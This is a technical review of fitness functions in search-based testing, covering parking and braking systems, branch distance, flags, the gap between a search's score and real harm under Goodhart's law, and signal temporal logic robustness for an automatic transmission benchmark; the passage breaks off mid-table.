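# Fitness functions in search-based testing of AI perception and driving systems, and where they diverge from real harm

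## How a search finds failures, and what its score stands for

Search-based testing uses optimisation to find failures in software. The tester writes a fitness function, which gives each test a number for how close it came to making the software fail, and an algorithm then looks for the tests with the best numbers. In the teaching slides *Search-Based Test Generation*, Fraser traces the idea to a 1976 paper by Webb Miller and David Spooner on ordinary program code. For such code, the number is now usually the branch distance, which is roughly how far the values in a condition are from sending the program down the wanted path. Engineers now also use the method on image classifiers, driver-assistance features, drones and whole self-driving systems.

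Fraser writes that conventional research on software testing looked for ways to construct test cases, while search-based testing needs only a way to judge how good a test case is. The algorithm constructs the test cases instead of the tester, so the results depend heavily on how those cases are judged.

One of the first driving systems tested this way was an automated parking system at the carmaker DaimlerChrysler. Joachim Wegener, of its research department, and Oliver Bühler, of the firm STZ Softwaretechnik, began publishing on it in 2003. Hauer and Holzmüller (2019), in *Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen*, count that work and the pair's later tests of a braking assistant as the initial research on searching for failures in driving functions. The parking system calculates a manoeuvre for getting the car into a space, and the search looks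 for situations in which that manoeuvre goes wrong.

### The loop

The tester first describes a parking situation as a list of numbers. Suppose four are enough: the length of the space, the car's sideways distance from the row of parked cars, how far past the space the car starts, and its starting angle. The tester gives each number a range and fixes everything else, such as the street, the kerb and the size of the car. One value for each number makes one test, or scenario. If each number can take 100 values, there are 100 million scenarios, and trying them all at one minute per simulated run would take about 190 years.

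The search starts with a small population of scenarios, such as twenty picked at random. The system under test parks the simulated car in each one, the simulator records where the car went, and the fitness function turns that record into a score. In this example, the score is the smallest distance between the moving car and the parked cars around it, and the search favours lower scores. A score of only "hit" or "no hit" would give the search little guidance, because nearly all of the first twenty runs would probably end in "no hit" and could not be ranked against each other.

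The search then selects parents, often by binary tournament, which draws two scenarios at random, keeps the one with the better score, and repeats until there are enough parents. How strongly to favour better scores is a matter of judgement. Fraser notes that weak selection makes the search stagnate, while selection that is too strong makes it converge too early on scenarios that happened to score well at the start.

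The search then combines pairs of parents. Suppose one scenario has a 5.2 m space, 0.8 m to the side, 0.5 m past the space and an angle of 2°, and another has 6.0 m, 1.4 m, 1.0 m and −4°. Swapping everything after the second number gives two children, one of which has the tight space of the first parent and the awkward angle of the second. The next simulation tests whether that combination is harder for the parking system than either parent was. Mutation also adds a small random change, so −4° might become −5.1°. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, a driving study by Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), draws this change from a normal distribution centred on zero and cuts off any value that would leave the permitted range.

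The search runs each child scenario in the simulator, scores it, and uses the scores to choose the next population from the child and older scenarios. It repeats this until the time or simulation budget runs out.

Nothing in these steps contains any knowledge of parking. All of that sits in the list of numbers, the simulator and the fitness function.

### Distance and time to collision

Most driving studies score a test by how close two road users came to each other, in space or in time. For distance, the simulator reports both positions at every time step, and the score is the smallest gap between them during the run.

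Time to collision is the time until the two would touch if both kept their present speed and course. For a car heading straight at something, it is the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

20 m ÷ 10 m/s = 2 s

If the same 20 m gap closes at 2 m/s, the time to collision is 10 s. If the gap is not closing, the time to collision is infinite, even at a distance of half a metre. The two measures can therefore rank the same pair of tests in opposite orders. A car moving slowly half a metre from a wall looks more dangerous by distance than a car driving fast towards a stopped van 20 m away, but less dangerous by time to collision.

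Both measures also leave out how hard the car can brake. If the obstacle in the 2 s example is standing still and the car brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 m to stop, half the distance it has. On an icy road that allows only 2 m/s², it needs 25 m and crashes. The time to collision when braking began was 2 s in both cases. Some later work on motorway driving uses a required safe gap, which accounts for braking.

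### Several scores at once

A tester can combine several measures into one score. *PAFOT* (2024), a method for testing autonomous vehicles, calculates a single fitness value from four measures: the minimum estimated time to collision, the minimum distance to another vehicle, a safety distance, and the execution time of the scenario. This is convenient, but combining metres and seconds sets how much one counts against the other, whether or not anyone chose that weighting deliberately.

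The alternative is to keep the scores separate and compare tests by dominance. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025), one test dominates another if it scores at least as well on every measure and better on at least one.

*Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (Sorokin, 2024) tested an industrial partner's automated valet parking system, a modern system similar to DaimlerChrysler's. The car drives itself to a free space while a simulated pedestrian crosses its path from the right. Three numbers define each scenario: the car's speed (0.1 to 3 m/s), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 2 m/s) and the time at which the pedestrian sets off (0 to 5 s). One score measures how close the front of the car came to the pedestrian, and the other measures how fast the car was going at that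 moment. The search looks for scenarios in which the car is both close to the pedestrian and moving fast.

Here are three invented results:

| Test | Closest distance | Car's speed at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 m | 1.0 m/s |
| B | 0.6 m | 0.8 m/s |
| C | 0.9 m | 2.5 m/s |

Test A dominates test B because the car came nearer and was going faster in A. Neither A nor C dominates the other, since the car came nearer in A but was going faster in C, so the search keeps both. The tests that no other test dominates form the Pareto set. NSGA-II, the algorithm used in many driving studies, ranks its population of tests by dominance. Among tests of equal rank, it favours those whose scores are far from their neighbours' scores, which stops the whole population from crowding around one type of near miss.

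Sorokin added a classifier to NSGA-II. Every few generations, it learns from the finished runs which regions of the three-number space tend to produce failures, and the search draws new tests from those regions. After 1,000 simulations, this method found an average of 93 distinct failing tests over ten repetitions, compared with 69 for an older method that guides the search with decision trees and 28 for random sampling. It therefore found about three times as many as random sampling, on a problem small enough for random sampling to do reasonably well. The paper leaves open whether the classifier would help as much with a system that rarely fails.

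Sorokin divided the two scores into a grid of 50 by 50 cells and counted two failures as distinct if they fell into different cells. Ninety-three failures that differ in distance and speed could still come from one bug.

### Choosing the score

*Automatic Testing of an Autonomous Parking System Using Evolutionary Computation* (Bühler and Wegener, 2004), a DaimlerChrysler study, compared two fitness functions on the same system, a distance criterion and an area criterion. Both rate the quality of the parking manoeuvre automatically. The optimisation converged faster with the area criterion, which Bühler and Wegener recommended as an efficient way to find functional errors. They reported the same outcome in *Evaluation of Different Fitness Functions for the Evolutionary Testing*, presented at a conference on evolutionary computation that year.

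Faster convergence is an advantage when every score requires a simulation, but it means only that the algorithm settled on its best scores sooner. A score can be easy to optimise and still be a poor guide, so a tester has to check separately which of the two criteria agrees better with what a driver or a safety engineer would call bad parking. The pair's later journal article, *Evolutionary functional testing* (Bühler and Wegener, 2008), went some way towards such a check. In its two automotive case studies, the method was effective at finding faults, and for one application the article compares the search with choosing tests manually or at random.

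In *Evolutionary functional black-box testing in an industrial setting*, Vos, Lindlar and colleagues (2013) applied evolutionary testing in series production at Daimler and the engineering firm Berner & Mattner. They found that it scaled to real systems, but that creating the fitness functions took so much time that it held back wider use.

Small flaws in a score are also easy to miss. If the score measures only the distance between the car and a pedestrian, a pedestrian who walks into the rear door of a passing car gets the same score as one the car runs down. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) tested a valet parking system with a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and measured distance only to the front of the car to steer the search toward realistic and meaningful collisions.

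*From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) scores a traffic scenario by its conflict times, where a shorter time means a collision is more likely. The method subtracts each conflict time from a fixed cut-off, averages the results over all conflicts in the scenario, and adds the result for the most dangerous conflict to that average. With a cut-off of 3 s, a scenario with a single conflict at 1 s scores 2 + 2 = 4. Adding a second, milder conflict at 2 s lowers the average to 1.5 and the score to 3.5, so the search ranks the scenario lower even though the traffic is no safer. This probably matters little in practice, since the worst conflict still counts for more than the others.

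### Fitness, oracle and harm

The fitness function ranks tests during the search, while a separate rule, the oracle, classifies each finished run as a pass or a fail. In a lane-keeping example from Sorokin and colleagues, the fitness is the car's greatest distance from the centre line, and the oracle counts the run as a failure when that distance exceeds a threshold. Harm is distinct from both. It is the injury, damage or danger in the world that motivates the testing.

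In the lane-keeping case, fitness and oracle agree, because a worse score always means a run closer to the threshold. In other cases, a search can optimize its score without finding anything the oracle counts as a failure. Suppose the valet parking search used distance as its only score. In one test, the car sees the pedestrian and stops, as it should, and the pedestrian walks on until they touch the bumper. The distance is zero, which is the best score a test can get, but the oracle passes the run because the industrial partner's requirement to keep 0.8 m from other objects applies only while the car is moving. A search on distance alone would go on to generate more tests of this kind. The second score, speed at the closest point, helps steer the search toward other tests.

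The oracle in Sorokin's study fails a run when the car's speed exceeds 0.1 m/s and a converted distance value exceeds 0.8. That value approaches 0 when the pedestrian is far away and reaches 1 in a collision, so the 0.8 threshold is not the 0.8 m in the requirement. The requirement itself is a company's judgement about what is safe in a car park. Each of these steps may be sensible, but each can also make the oracle's verdict differ from the actual danger.

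*APSFuzz* (Bu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a recent test of the parking module in the open-source driving system Autoware, shows more clearly how far a search's measure of failure can drift from real harm. Under its four oracles, a run failed if the car hit something, made no driving decision for 50 seconds, had not parked within 120 seconds, or ended up more than 15 degrees out of line with the space. The test found 74 failing scenarios, which came from five root causes. Only 8 of the scenarios were collisions. In 32 the car got stuck, in 19 it ran out of time, and in 15 it ended up crooked.

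Those are real failures of a parking system, but most of them would hurt nobody. A car parked at 16 degrees fails and one at 14 degrees passes, with no difference in harm. A collision oracle gives the same result for a scratched bumper and a crushed leg, and it passes a run in which a pedestrian has to jump out of the way. A better search does not close this gap between oracle and harm, because the search receives only the score.

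Hauer and Holzmüller point out that if testers judge a driving system by its worst case, and measure the worst case by distance, the best system is one that always keeps as far away from everything as it can. In dense traffic, such a car might never change lanes. They propose a second search in the opposite direction, for the largest gap in the next lane that the system still refuses to use.

### Why a search is exposed to Goodhart's law

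A fitness function is a measurable proxy for what testers care about. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide to a goal once people optimise the measure itself. The economist Charles Goodhart's original statement, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), was about statistical regularities that collapse when someone uses them for control. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's open research glossary, attributes the familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

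A search is exposed to this because it selects extreme scores. Among parking tests picked at random, a small distance to the pedestrian may be a decent sign of danger. But a search returns only the few best-scoring tests out of a thousand or more, and those are where the score is most likely to mislead. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes two ways this happens. The first is ordinary statistical error. If score and danger correlate imperfectly, some tests will rank near the top because of that error rather than because they are dangerous, just as a basketball team that recruits on height alone will end up with some tall people who cannot play. The second is that strong optimisation pushes the search into regions where the correlation no longer exists, such as tests in which pedestrians walk into stationary cars. Weak optimisation may not reveal that such regions exist.

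How far a high score can be trusted depends on how often the measure is very wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between a measure and the true goal as the measure climbs. A very high score still mostly reflects the goal if very large errors are rare enough, but if they are common, it mostly reflects error, and further optimisation becomes useless (the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form). Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and found the same pattern when both have light tails, meaning that extreme values of either are rare.

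These theorems apply only loosely to driving tests, because they describe what happens as a score keeps rising, whereas a distance score stops at zero. The practical question is what share of the tests that score at or near zero are dangerous, rather than scoring that low for some other reason.

When a top-scoring test shows no real failure, a tester can replay it, see the car standing still, and discard the result, wasting only computing time. Replaying tests can't reveal failures that the search missed because harmless tests scored better. These missed failures matter most when a search finds no failures at all. Hauer and Holzmüller propose treating a system as safe throughout a family of scenarios if it stays within safe limits in the worst scenario that the search can find. This argument works only if the scenario with the worst score is actually the most dangerous, and they warn that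 a badly derived fitness function can lead to false conclusions about a system's safety.

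## Reaching a branch in a program

A condition in a program, such as "if a is greater than 10", sends execution one of two ways, and each way is a branch. Testers often want a set of tests that takes every branch at least once, since a test cannot expose a fault in code it never runs. Random inputs quickly cover the branches that are easy to reach, but they rarely reach the others. For example, if a branch requires three whole numbers from 1 to 100 to be equal, a random test takes it about once in 10,000 tries.

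### Measuring how far a condition is from true

*Search-based Software Test Data Generation* (McMinn, 2004) surveys methods for this problem, beginning with Miller and Spooner's. In their 1976 method, the tester picks one route through the program and makes a straight-line copy containing only that route. The copy replaces each condition with a number that measures how close the condition is to holding, and numerical optimisation adjusts the inputs until every number is on the side of zero that means its condition holds. The copy could crash where the original never would. For example, if the original checks that an index lies inside an array before writing there, the copy writes even when the index is outside the array.

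Korel's 1990 version runs the real program with extra code that reports the values in each condition. When execution leaves the chosen route, a search starts on the condition where it left and tries to reduce a number called the branch distance. McMinn's example is a program that classifies triangles by their sides a, b and c, run with the input (10, 20, 30). Execution leaves the route at a condition that needs b to be greater than c, and the branch distance there is 30 − 20 = 10. Changing a has no effect on the distance, and lowering b increases it. Raising b reduces it, so the search takes larger and larger steps in that direction until b reaches 31 and the condition holds.

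Tracey and colleagues later added a constant K to the distance whenever the condition is false:

| Wanted condition | Distance while it is false |
|---|---|
| a = b | abs(a − b) + K |
| a ≠ b | K |
| a < b or a ≤ b | (a − b) + K |
| a > b or a ≥ b | (b − a) + K |
| a true/false value is true | K |
| A and B | distance of A + distance of B |
| A or B | the smaller of the two distances |

Once the condition holds, the distance is 0. Negation needs no separate rule, because "not (a < b)" is the same as a ≥ b.

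K, usually 1, ensures that the distance is zero only when the wanted condition is true. For example, if the condition is a > 10 and a is exactly 10, the plain difference is 0 although the condition is false. Adding K makes the distance 1.

The rule for "and" adds the two gaps whatever their units, so it sets their relative weights, as a combined driving score does.

### Conditions inside conditions

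Branch distance alone is no help when execution never gets as far as the condition in question. Some early work with genetic algorithms counted how many of the required conditions had come out right, but such a count moves in whole steps and stays flat in between. Joachim Wegener, of the DaimlerChrysler parking study, and colleagues combined the two measures:

score = approach level + normalised branch distance

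The approach level is the number of conditions between the point where execution left the route and the wanted branch. The branch distance is calculated at the condition where execution left, then normalised to the range from 0 up to 1, commonly with d/(d + 1), where d is the distance. Baars, Harman and colleagues (2011), in *Symbolic Search-Based Testing*, observed that the formula combining approach level and branch distance had changed little in more than a decade. Han, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, still use it with a different normalising function.

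Suppose the target sits inside two conditions:

```
if a > 10
    if b == 2 * a
        target
```

With K = 1, three inputs score as follows, and lower is better:

| Input (a, b) | Execution leaves at | Approach level | Branch distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 50) | first condition | 1 | (10 − 3) + 1 = 8 | 1 + 8/9 ≈ 1.89 |
| (12, 50) | second condition | 0 | (50 − 24) + 1 = 27 | 27/28 ≈ 0.96 |
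| (12, 24) | nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without normalisation, the first input would score 1 + 8 = 9 and the second 27. The search would then rank the input that fails the first condition above the one that passes it.

The formula handles conditions one at a time, which can be slow. Baars and colleagues give the example of three nested conditions, x = 0, then y = z, then x = z. A search might satisfy the first two with x = 0 and y = z = 7. The third condition then requires z to be 0, but changing z alone breaks the second, so the score gets worse before it can improve. They propose analysing the code beforehand and adding up the distances of all the conditions on the way to the target, whether or not execution has reached them. On industrial and open-source programs, this cut the number of test runs by an average of 23.41% for a local search like Korel's and 7.78% for a genetic algorithm.

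### The choice of normalising function

Arcuri (2013), in *It Really Does Matter How You Normalise the Branch Distance*, found several flaws in 1 − 1.001^(−d), the function that most of the literature used to scale branch distances into a fixed range. He proposed the simpler d/(d + β), where β is positive. Setting β to 1 gives the version in the example above. Both functions keep distances in the same order, but the gaps between scores are very different. Under the older function, the three inputs in the example score about 1.008, 0.027 and 0.

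The gaps matter to some search algorithms. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse test in order to escape a dead end, with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is how much worse the score is and T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. Yoo (2021), in *Normalisation of Fitness*, a set of lecture slides on Arcuri's result, derives how this probability depends on the current distance. The dependence is exponential with the older function and polynomial with the simpler one. For a step that makes the raw distance worse by 1, at T = 0.001, the formulas give these chances of acceptance:

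| Current distance | 1 − 1.001^(−d) | d/(d + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 99.9% |

With d/(d + 1), the search wanders almost freely when far from the branch and hardly at all when close. With the older function, its behavior changes much less with distance. Both columns use the same program and raw distances.

An algorithm that only ranks tests, such as one using binary tournaments, should be unaffected by this as long as different distances get different scores, but rounding can make those scores equal. Double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − 1.001^(−d) to exactly 1 once d passes roughly 37,500, whereas d/(d + 1) stays below 1 until d is around 10^16. Integer inputs commonly range up to two billion, so the older function would give many randomly chosen first tests identical scores.

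### Flags

A small change to the program can remove the guidance altogether. Suppose the programmer calculates the second condition earlier and stores the answer:

```
flag = (b == 2 * a)
if a > 10
    if flag
        target
```

The program behaves exactly as before, but a true/false value has only two distances, 0 and K. The inputs (12, 50), (12, 25) and (12, 23) therefore all score 0.5, and only (12, 24) scores 0, so the score no longer guides the search toward it. McMinn notes that an evolutionary search does no better than random search in this situation, which testers call the flag problem.

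The distance can also lead the search away from the target. In another of McMinn's examples, a program sets r to 0 if d is 0 and to 1/d otherwise, and the target needs r = 0. Only d = 0 reaches the target, but the score improves as d moves away from 0, since r falls from 0.5 at d = 2 to 0.025 at d = 40.

The usual remedy for flags is testability transformation, which rewrites the program to make it easier to search. A tool replaces the flag with the expression b == 2 * a, searches the rewritten copy for test inputs, and then discards the copy. *Testability transformation* (2004) reports an algorithm for removing flags that improved both the search and the coverage of the resulting tests. Flags set inside loops are harder to remove. If a program sets a flag to true and then goes through a list, switching the flag to false at the first negative number, no single expression can replace the flag.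 *Evolutionary testing in the presence of loop-assigned flags* (2004) extends the transformation to such cases.

The same idea works for other conditions that come out only true or false. *Advanced White-Box Heuristics for Search-Based Fuzzing of REST APIs* (2023), a paper on the web-service testing tool EvoMaster, gives the example of checking whether a text equals "Hello". The transformation replaces this check with the edit distance, the number of letters to insert, delete or change, so "Hallo" is 1 away. In *Automated Test Generation for Scratch Programs* (2022), which covers a programming language for children, the conditions include whether two figures on the screen are touching. The measure there is the straight-line distance between the figures, similar to what the parking searches measured between cars. Someone has to decide what "close" means for each kind of condition, which makes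 testing an ordinary program more like testing a driving system.

Getting a transformation to run in an existing tool can also be difficult. *Basic Block Coverage for Search-based Unit Testing and Crash Reproduction* (2022) describes an attempt to use one in EvoSuite, a tool that generates tests for Java classes. On every class, EvoSuite failed before the search began because the transformation was incompatible with EvoSuite's default search algorithm.

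Han and colleagues compress the flat regions of the input space without changing the program, so that a step of the same size moves the search further across them. They report faster convergence than plain hill climbing and a genetic algorithm. On a completely flat plateau, compression shortens the crossing but still doesn't show which direction to search.

### How flat real programs are

Albunian, Fraser and Sudholt (2020), in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in Unit Test Generation*, measured how common plateaus are. They chose 346 fairly complex Java classes and got usable data from 331. On each class, they took 30 random walks of 1,000 steps, changing a test slightly at each step and recording the score for every branch. They then ran EvoSuite's genetic algorithm 30 times for a minute each and compared how often it covered a branch with how the branch's score had changed during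 the walks.

The landscapes were mostly plateaus, where the score stays constant as the test changes. The score stayed constant for the first 114 steps on average for branches that both the genetic algorithm and the walks usually covered, and for 516 steps for branches that neither usually covered. More rugged branches, whose scores had many peaks and dips, were easier to cover, with a correlation of about 0.49 between one measure of ruggedness and the success rate. Researchers normally regard ruggedness as bad for a search because the search gets trapped, but a rugged score, unlike a plateau, at least changes when the test does.

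Flags were one cause. The most common type of condition, among easy and hard branches alike, was the type that Java mostly produces from true/false values. Private methods were another cause, because a test cannot call them directly. The score covers only conditions inside the method that contains the branch, so it doesn't change until a public method happens to call the private one. Exceptions were a third cause, because a method that stops with an error never reaches its later conditions. That happened in 42% of calls to the methods containing hard branches, against 8% for easy ones. Removing flags would therefore fix only part of the problem, and Albunian and colleagues also suggest extending the distance across method calls.

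Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025), in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, repeated the study on 23 web services with EvoMaster, where a test is a series of requests sent over the network. The landscapes were even flatter, with the longest stretch without any change in score taking up 82% of a walk on average. Of the 7,029 branches analysed, 4,437 were hard, meaning that neither the guided search nor the random walk covered them in half of its runs. That leaves out another 2,008 branches that execution came up to but no run took. Many of those involve checks for missing values, some of which the compiler adds, and may be impossible to trigger from outside the service.

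### Random against evolutionary search

If so much of a program is flat, a guided search may gain little over guessing. Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues compared the two in *Random or Evolutionary Search for Object-Oriented Test Suite Generation?*, using EvoSuite for both so that differences between tools could not affect the result. They drew 1,000 classes at random from 110 open-source Java projects, kept the 975 that worked, and ran each method 100 times on each class, for two minutes per run.

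| Method | Average branch coverage |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 69.10% |
| Chemical reaction optimisation, another evolutionary method | 68.87% |
| Random search with seeding | 68.76% |
| Random search without seeding | 65.22% |

Seeding means collecting constants from the program, such as the 10 in "a > 10", and trying them as inputs. The genetic algorithm also used seeding. Adding seeding to random search gained about 3.5 percentage points, roughly ten times the genetic algorithm's lead over seeded random search.

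The genetic algorithm and seeded random search did not differ significantly on 78% of classes. The genetic algorithm was significantly better on 114 classes and significantly worse on 103. Many of the classes were easy, and random search covered everything in about 400 of them.

The types of branch explain most of the rest. Of 11,632 branches in the compiled code, only 3,631, or 31%, compared numbers in a way that could give the search a slope to follow. Where the runs showed a slope, the genetic algorithm covered 5,037 branches and random search covered 4,548. On plateaus, random search covered more branches, 3,817 compared with 3,508 for the genetic algorithm. Shamshiri and colleagues suspect that the genetic algorithm spends too long making small changes to existing tests, while random search keeps creating new objects and sequences of calls.

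EvoSuite's scoring was also part of the reason. It scored a whole set of tests by adding up the normalised distances of all the branches. Suppose one set narrowly misses ten branches, scoring 0.5 on each, for a total of 5. Another set takes four of them but is far from the other six, scoring 0.99 on each, for a total of 5.94. The first set wins because its total is lower, although it takes none of the branches. Shamshiri and colleagues give this as the reason random search did better on 23 classes even when they counted only branches with a slope.

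Keeping an archive of every test that covers something new largely fixes this, because the search can then drop the branches those tests cover from the score. With the archive, the genetic algorithm was significantly better than random search on 163 classes and worse on 75. Running the search for longer helped less than adding the archive. After ten minutes without the archive, average coverage was 69.81% against 68.95%.

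These results come from Java classes with mostly short methods. Earlier comparisons on procedural code, which tends to have longer functions with more inputs, found that guided search always beat random search. Whether a fitness function is worth using therefore depends on how much of the program it can guide the search through, which a tester can check with a few random walks before running a long search.

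### What a score of zero guarantees

Despite these weaknesses, branch distance has an advantage over the parking distance, which could fall to zero because a pedestrian walked into a stationary car. For a single branch, a distance of zero means that the program took the branch, because the distance is computed from the same values that decided which way execution went. Branch distance therefore matches its target at the extreme, where Goodhart's law makes other proxies least trustworthy.

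Flags and misleading distances therefore waste time and leave branches uncovered, but they do not produce false successes. The guarantee depends on the tool recording distances correctly. McMinn describes a loop in which the target runs only on the last pass. A tool that takes its distance from the first pass will record a miss even when the program later runs the target. Tracey fixed this by using the smallest distance over all passes. The guarantee also covers only one branch at a time, as EvoSuite's summed score showed.

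A search that ends above zero proves much less. The branch may be unreachable, or the search may have needed another minute.

### A reached branch and a found bug

The proxy is safe only for reaching a branch, but testers want to find bugs. McMinn's survey includes a function that takes a number n from 0 to 10 and should return n + 1, except that 10 should wrap round to 0. In the faulty version, the programmer has written n > 10 instead of n ≥ 10. Together, the inputs 5 and 11 cover both branches. Input 5 correctly returns 6, and 11 is outside the permitted range, so no requirement applies to it. The two tests achieve 100% branch coverage without exposing the bug, which appears only when the input is 10 and the function returns 11 instead of 0.

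Branch coverage also comes without an oracle. McMinn noted in 2004 that people still had to inspect the outputs by hand.

Sahin and colleagues recorded both coverage and detected faults, which gives some idea of how well one predicts the other. Averaged over the 23 services, the guided search ran 47.4% of the lines and found 46.4 faults, while the random walk ran 31.2% and found 17.7. Higher coverage generally went with more faults, then, but the size of the difference was a poor guide. These are four of the services, with the guided search first in each pair:

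| Service | Line coverage | Average faults found |
|---|---|---|
| reservations-api | 53.1% / 45.0% | 106.0 / 7.8 |
| rest-ncs | 84.2% / 15.9% | 0 / 0 |
| catwatch | 43.5% / 34.6% | 94.4 / 152.1 |
| rest-scs | 62.6% / 11.7% | 3.1 / 18.8 |

On reservations-api, eight extra points of coverage came with nearly fourteen times as many faults. On rest-ncs, 68 extra points came with no extra faults, perhaps because the service has none that the tool can detect. In the last two rows, the search with less coverage has the higher average number of faults because of a few extreme runs, including one with 2,700 faults on catwatch. In a typical run, the guided search found more faults there too.

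The two methods also generate different kinds of tests, so the comparison cannot show that coverage itself caused the difference. It does suggest that coverage is mainly useful as a warning when it is low. Testers of neural networks later adopted a similar measure that counts activated neurons instead of branches, and it is also unclear how much a high score on that measure shows.

One way to close the gap is to add a branch that the program takes when the bug occurs. Korel and Al-Yami did this with assertions, which are a programmer's statements of what must be true at a given point, such as "i is greater than 0". Their tool rewrites each assertion as a condition that leads to a line reporting a violation, then searches for an input that reaches that line. They put assertions into nine Pascal programs and made 25 faulty versions. The search found an input that broke an assertion, and so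 revealed a fault, 92% of the time. That figure depends on having an assertion that the fault will break.

Tracey and colleagues built the score from the specification. For the counter, the search looks for a permitted input that gives a wrong output. The ordinary distance rules turn this condition into a score that reaches zero at n = 10. The first version of the score was flat from n = 0 to n = 9, because the rule for "or" takes the smaller of two distances and one of them never changed. Splitting the requirement into two searches restored the slope. Later work extended this arithmetic to requirements about behaviour over time.

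Tracey applied the method to part of a nuclear protection system with about 2,000 lines of code. A tool had planted some 170 small faults in the code that changed how it behaved. Simulated annealing and a genetic algorithm caught all of them, but the simpler methods, hill climbing and random search, also caught more than 90% each.

Tracey and colleagues also searched for errors in an industrial engine controller, using the lines that raise exceptions as targets. The search reached several of these lines, and each would have counted as a success by the search's score. The engineers found that the inputs that reached them could never occur in a running engine.

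## An automatic transmission and a learned braking system: distance to breaking a requirement

A branch condition compares values at one moment, but requirements for a gearbox or a braking system cover a stretch of time. For example, a car might have to stay under some speed for 20 seconds, or start braking within half a second of a warning. These systems output signals, which are values that change during a run. To use the idea of branch distance here, a tester needs a distance calculated from the whole recording of those signals.

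Signal temporal logic (STL) can be used to measure how far a recording is from breaking a requirement. An STL formula combines comparisons such as "speed < 120" using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time, such as "always during the first 20 seconds" or "eventually within 5 seconds". Applied to a recording, the formula gives a number called the robustness, which *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) describes as a measure of how robustly the formula is true or false. The robustness is positive if the recording meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. Falsification is the search for an input that makes the robustness negative.

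### The rules beside those for branch distance

Branch distance is for making a condition true, so it is easiest to compare with robustness if both have the job of breaking a requirement:

| Requirement to break | Branch distance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| x < c | (c − x) + K | c − x |
| A and B | the smaller of the two | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | the sum of the two | the larger of the two |
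| always A, over a period | no rule | the smallest value of A in the period |
| eventually A, over a period | no rule | the largest value of A in the period |

"Always" joins the conditions at each moment with "and", so it takes the minimum of their values, while "eventually" joins them with "or" and takes the maximum.

At a single moment, branch distance and robustness differ mainly in how they score "or". To break "A or B", the search has to break both parts. If the margins are 3 and 4, branch distance adds them to get 7 (leaving out K), so progress on either part improves the score. Robustness uses only the larger margin, 4, so reducing the 3 to 1 doesn't change the score.

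Robustness also has no constant K and doesn't stop at zero. Peltomäki and Porres (2024) point out in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* that a value of exactly zero is therefore ambiguous. Values below zero show how far past the limit the system went.

The robustness score for an "always" requirement is a minimum over time, so a single moment usually decides it. Against a limit of 120, a car that peaks at 119 for an instant gets the same score as one that holds 119 for 20 seconds.

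### Ten numbers for a gearbox

*Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems* (Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos, 2015) proposed a simulated car with an automatic transmission as a standard benchmark, partly because the simulation runs quickly. The inputs are the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. The outputs are the car's speed, the engine speed and the selected gear.

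One of the benchmark's requirements, AT1, is that the speed stays under 120 for the first 20 seconds. Its robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that time. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through this case, describing the driver's behaviour over 50 seconds with ten numbers: seven throttle settings and three brake settings at evenly spaced times. The simulator fills in the values between them. With full throttle at the first three points, none afterwards and no braking, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, for a robustness of about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, which breaks the requirement with a robustness of about −0.2.

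Flooring the pedal for the whole run therefore exceeds the limit by only 0.2, so very few inputs break it. Random sampling found none of them in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each.

### The scale problem

Requirements with several parts bring back the problem of combining different units. Suppose a car must always stay under 120 km/h and its engine always under 4,500 rpm (limits chosen for illustration):

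| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 118 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Peak engine speed | 3,000 rpm | 4,470 rpm |
| Margins | 2 and 1,500 | 20 and 30 |
| Robustness | 2 | 20 |
| Margins divided by their limits | 0.017 and 0.333 | 0.167 and 0.007 |
| Smaller of these | 0.017 | 0.007 |

A is much closer to failure than B when measured by robustness, but B is closer when each margin is divided by its limit. Zhang and colleagues call this dependence on units the scale problem.

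A difference in scale can also hide one signal completely. One of their examples requires the car's speed to be above 20 whenever the engine is above 4,000 rpm. In logic, "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q", so the robustness at each moment is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 50, those values are 1,000 and 30, so the score is 1,000. It would still be 1,000 if the search slowed the car to 21. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would make this worse. This matters in practice because, according to Zhang and colleagues, most industrial requirements have this form, where an event must trigger a response.

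Rescaling the signals is the obvious remedy. Peltomäki and Porres divide positive robustness values by an upper bound, mainly because learning algorithms tend to work better with numbers between 0 and 1. To calculate the bound, the tester must know the range of every input and output.

Rescaling can also backfire. Zhang and colleagues tested the requirement that speed stays below a limit and the engine stays below 4,780 rpm. They multiplied the speed and its limit by a constant, which leaves the car's behaviour and the requirement unchanged, and ran an existing tool called Breach 30 times on each of five versions of the speed limit. These are the average numbers of successful runs out of 30, with their own method alongside:

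| Speed multiplied by | Breach | Treating the parts separately |
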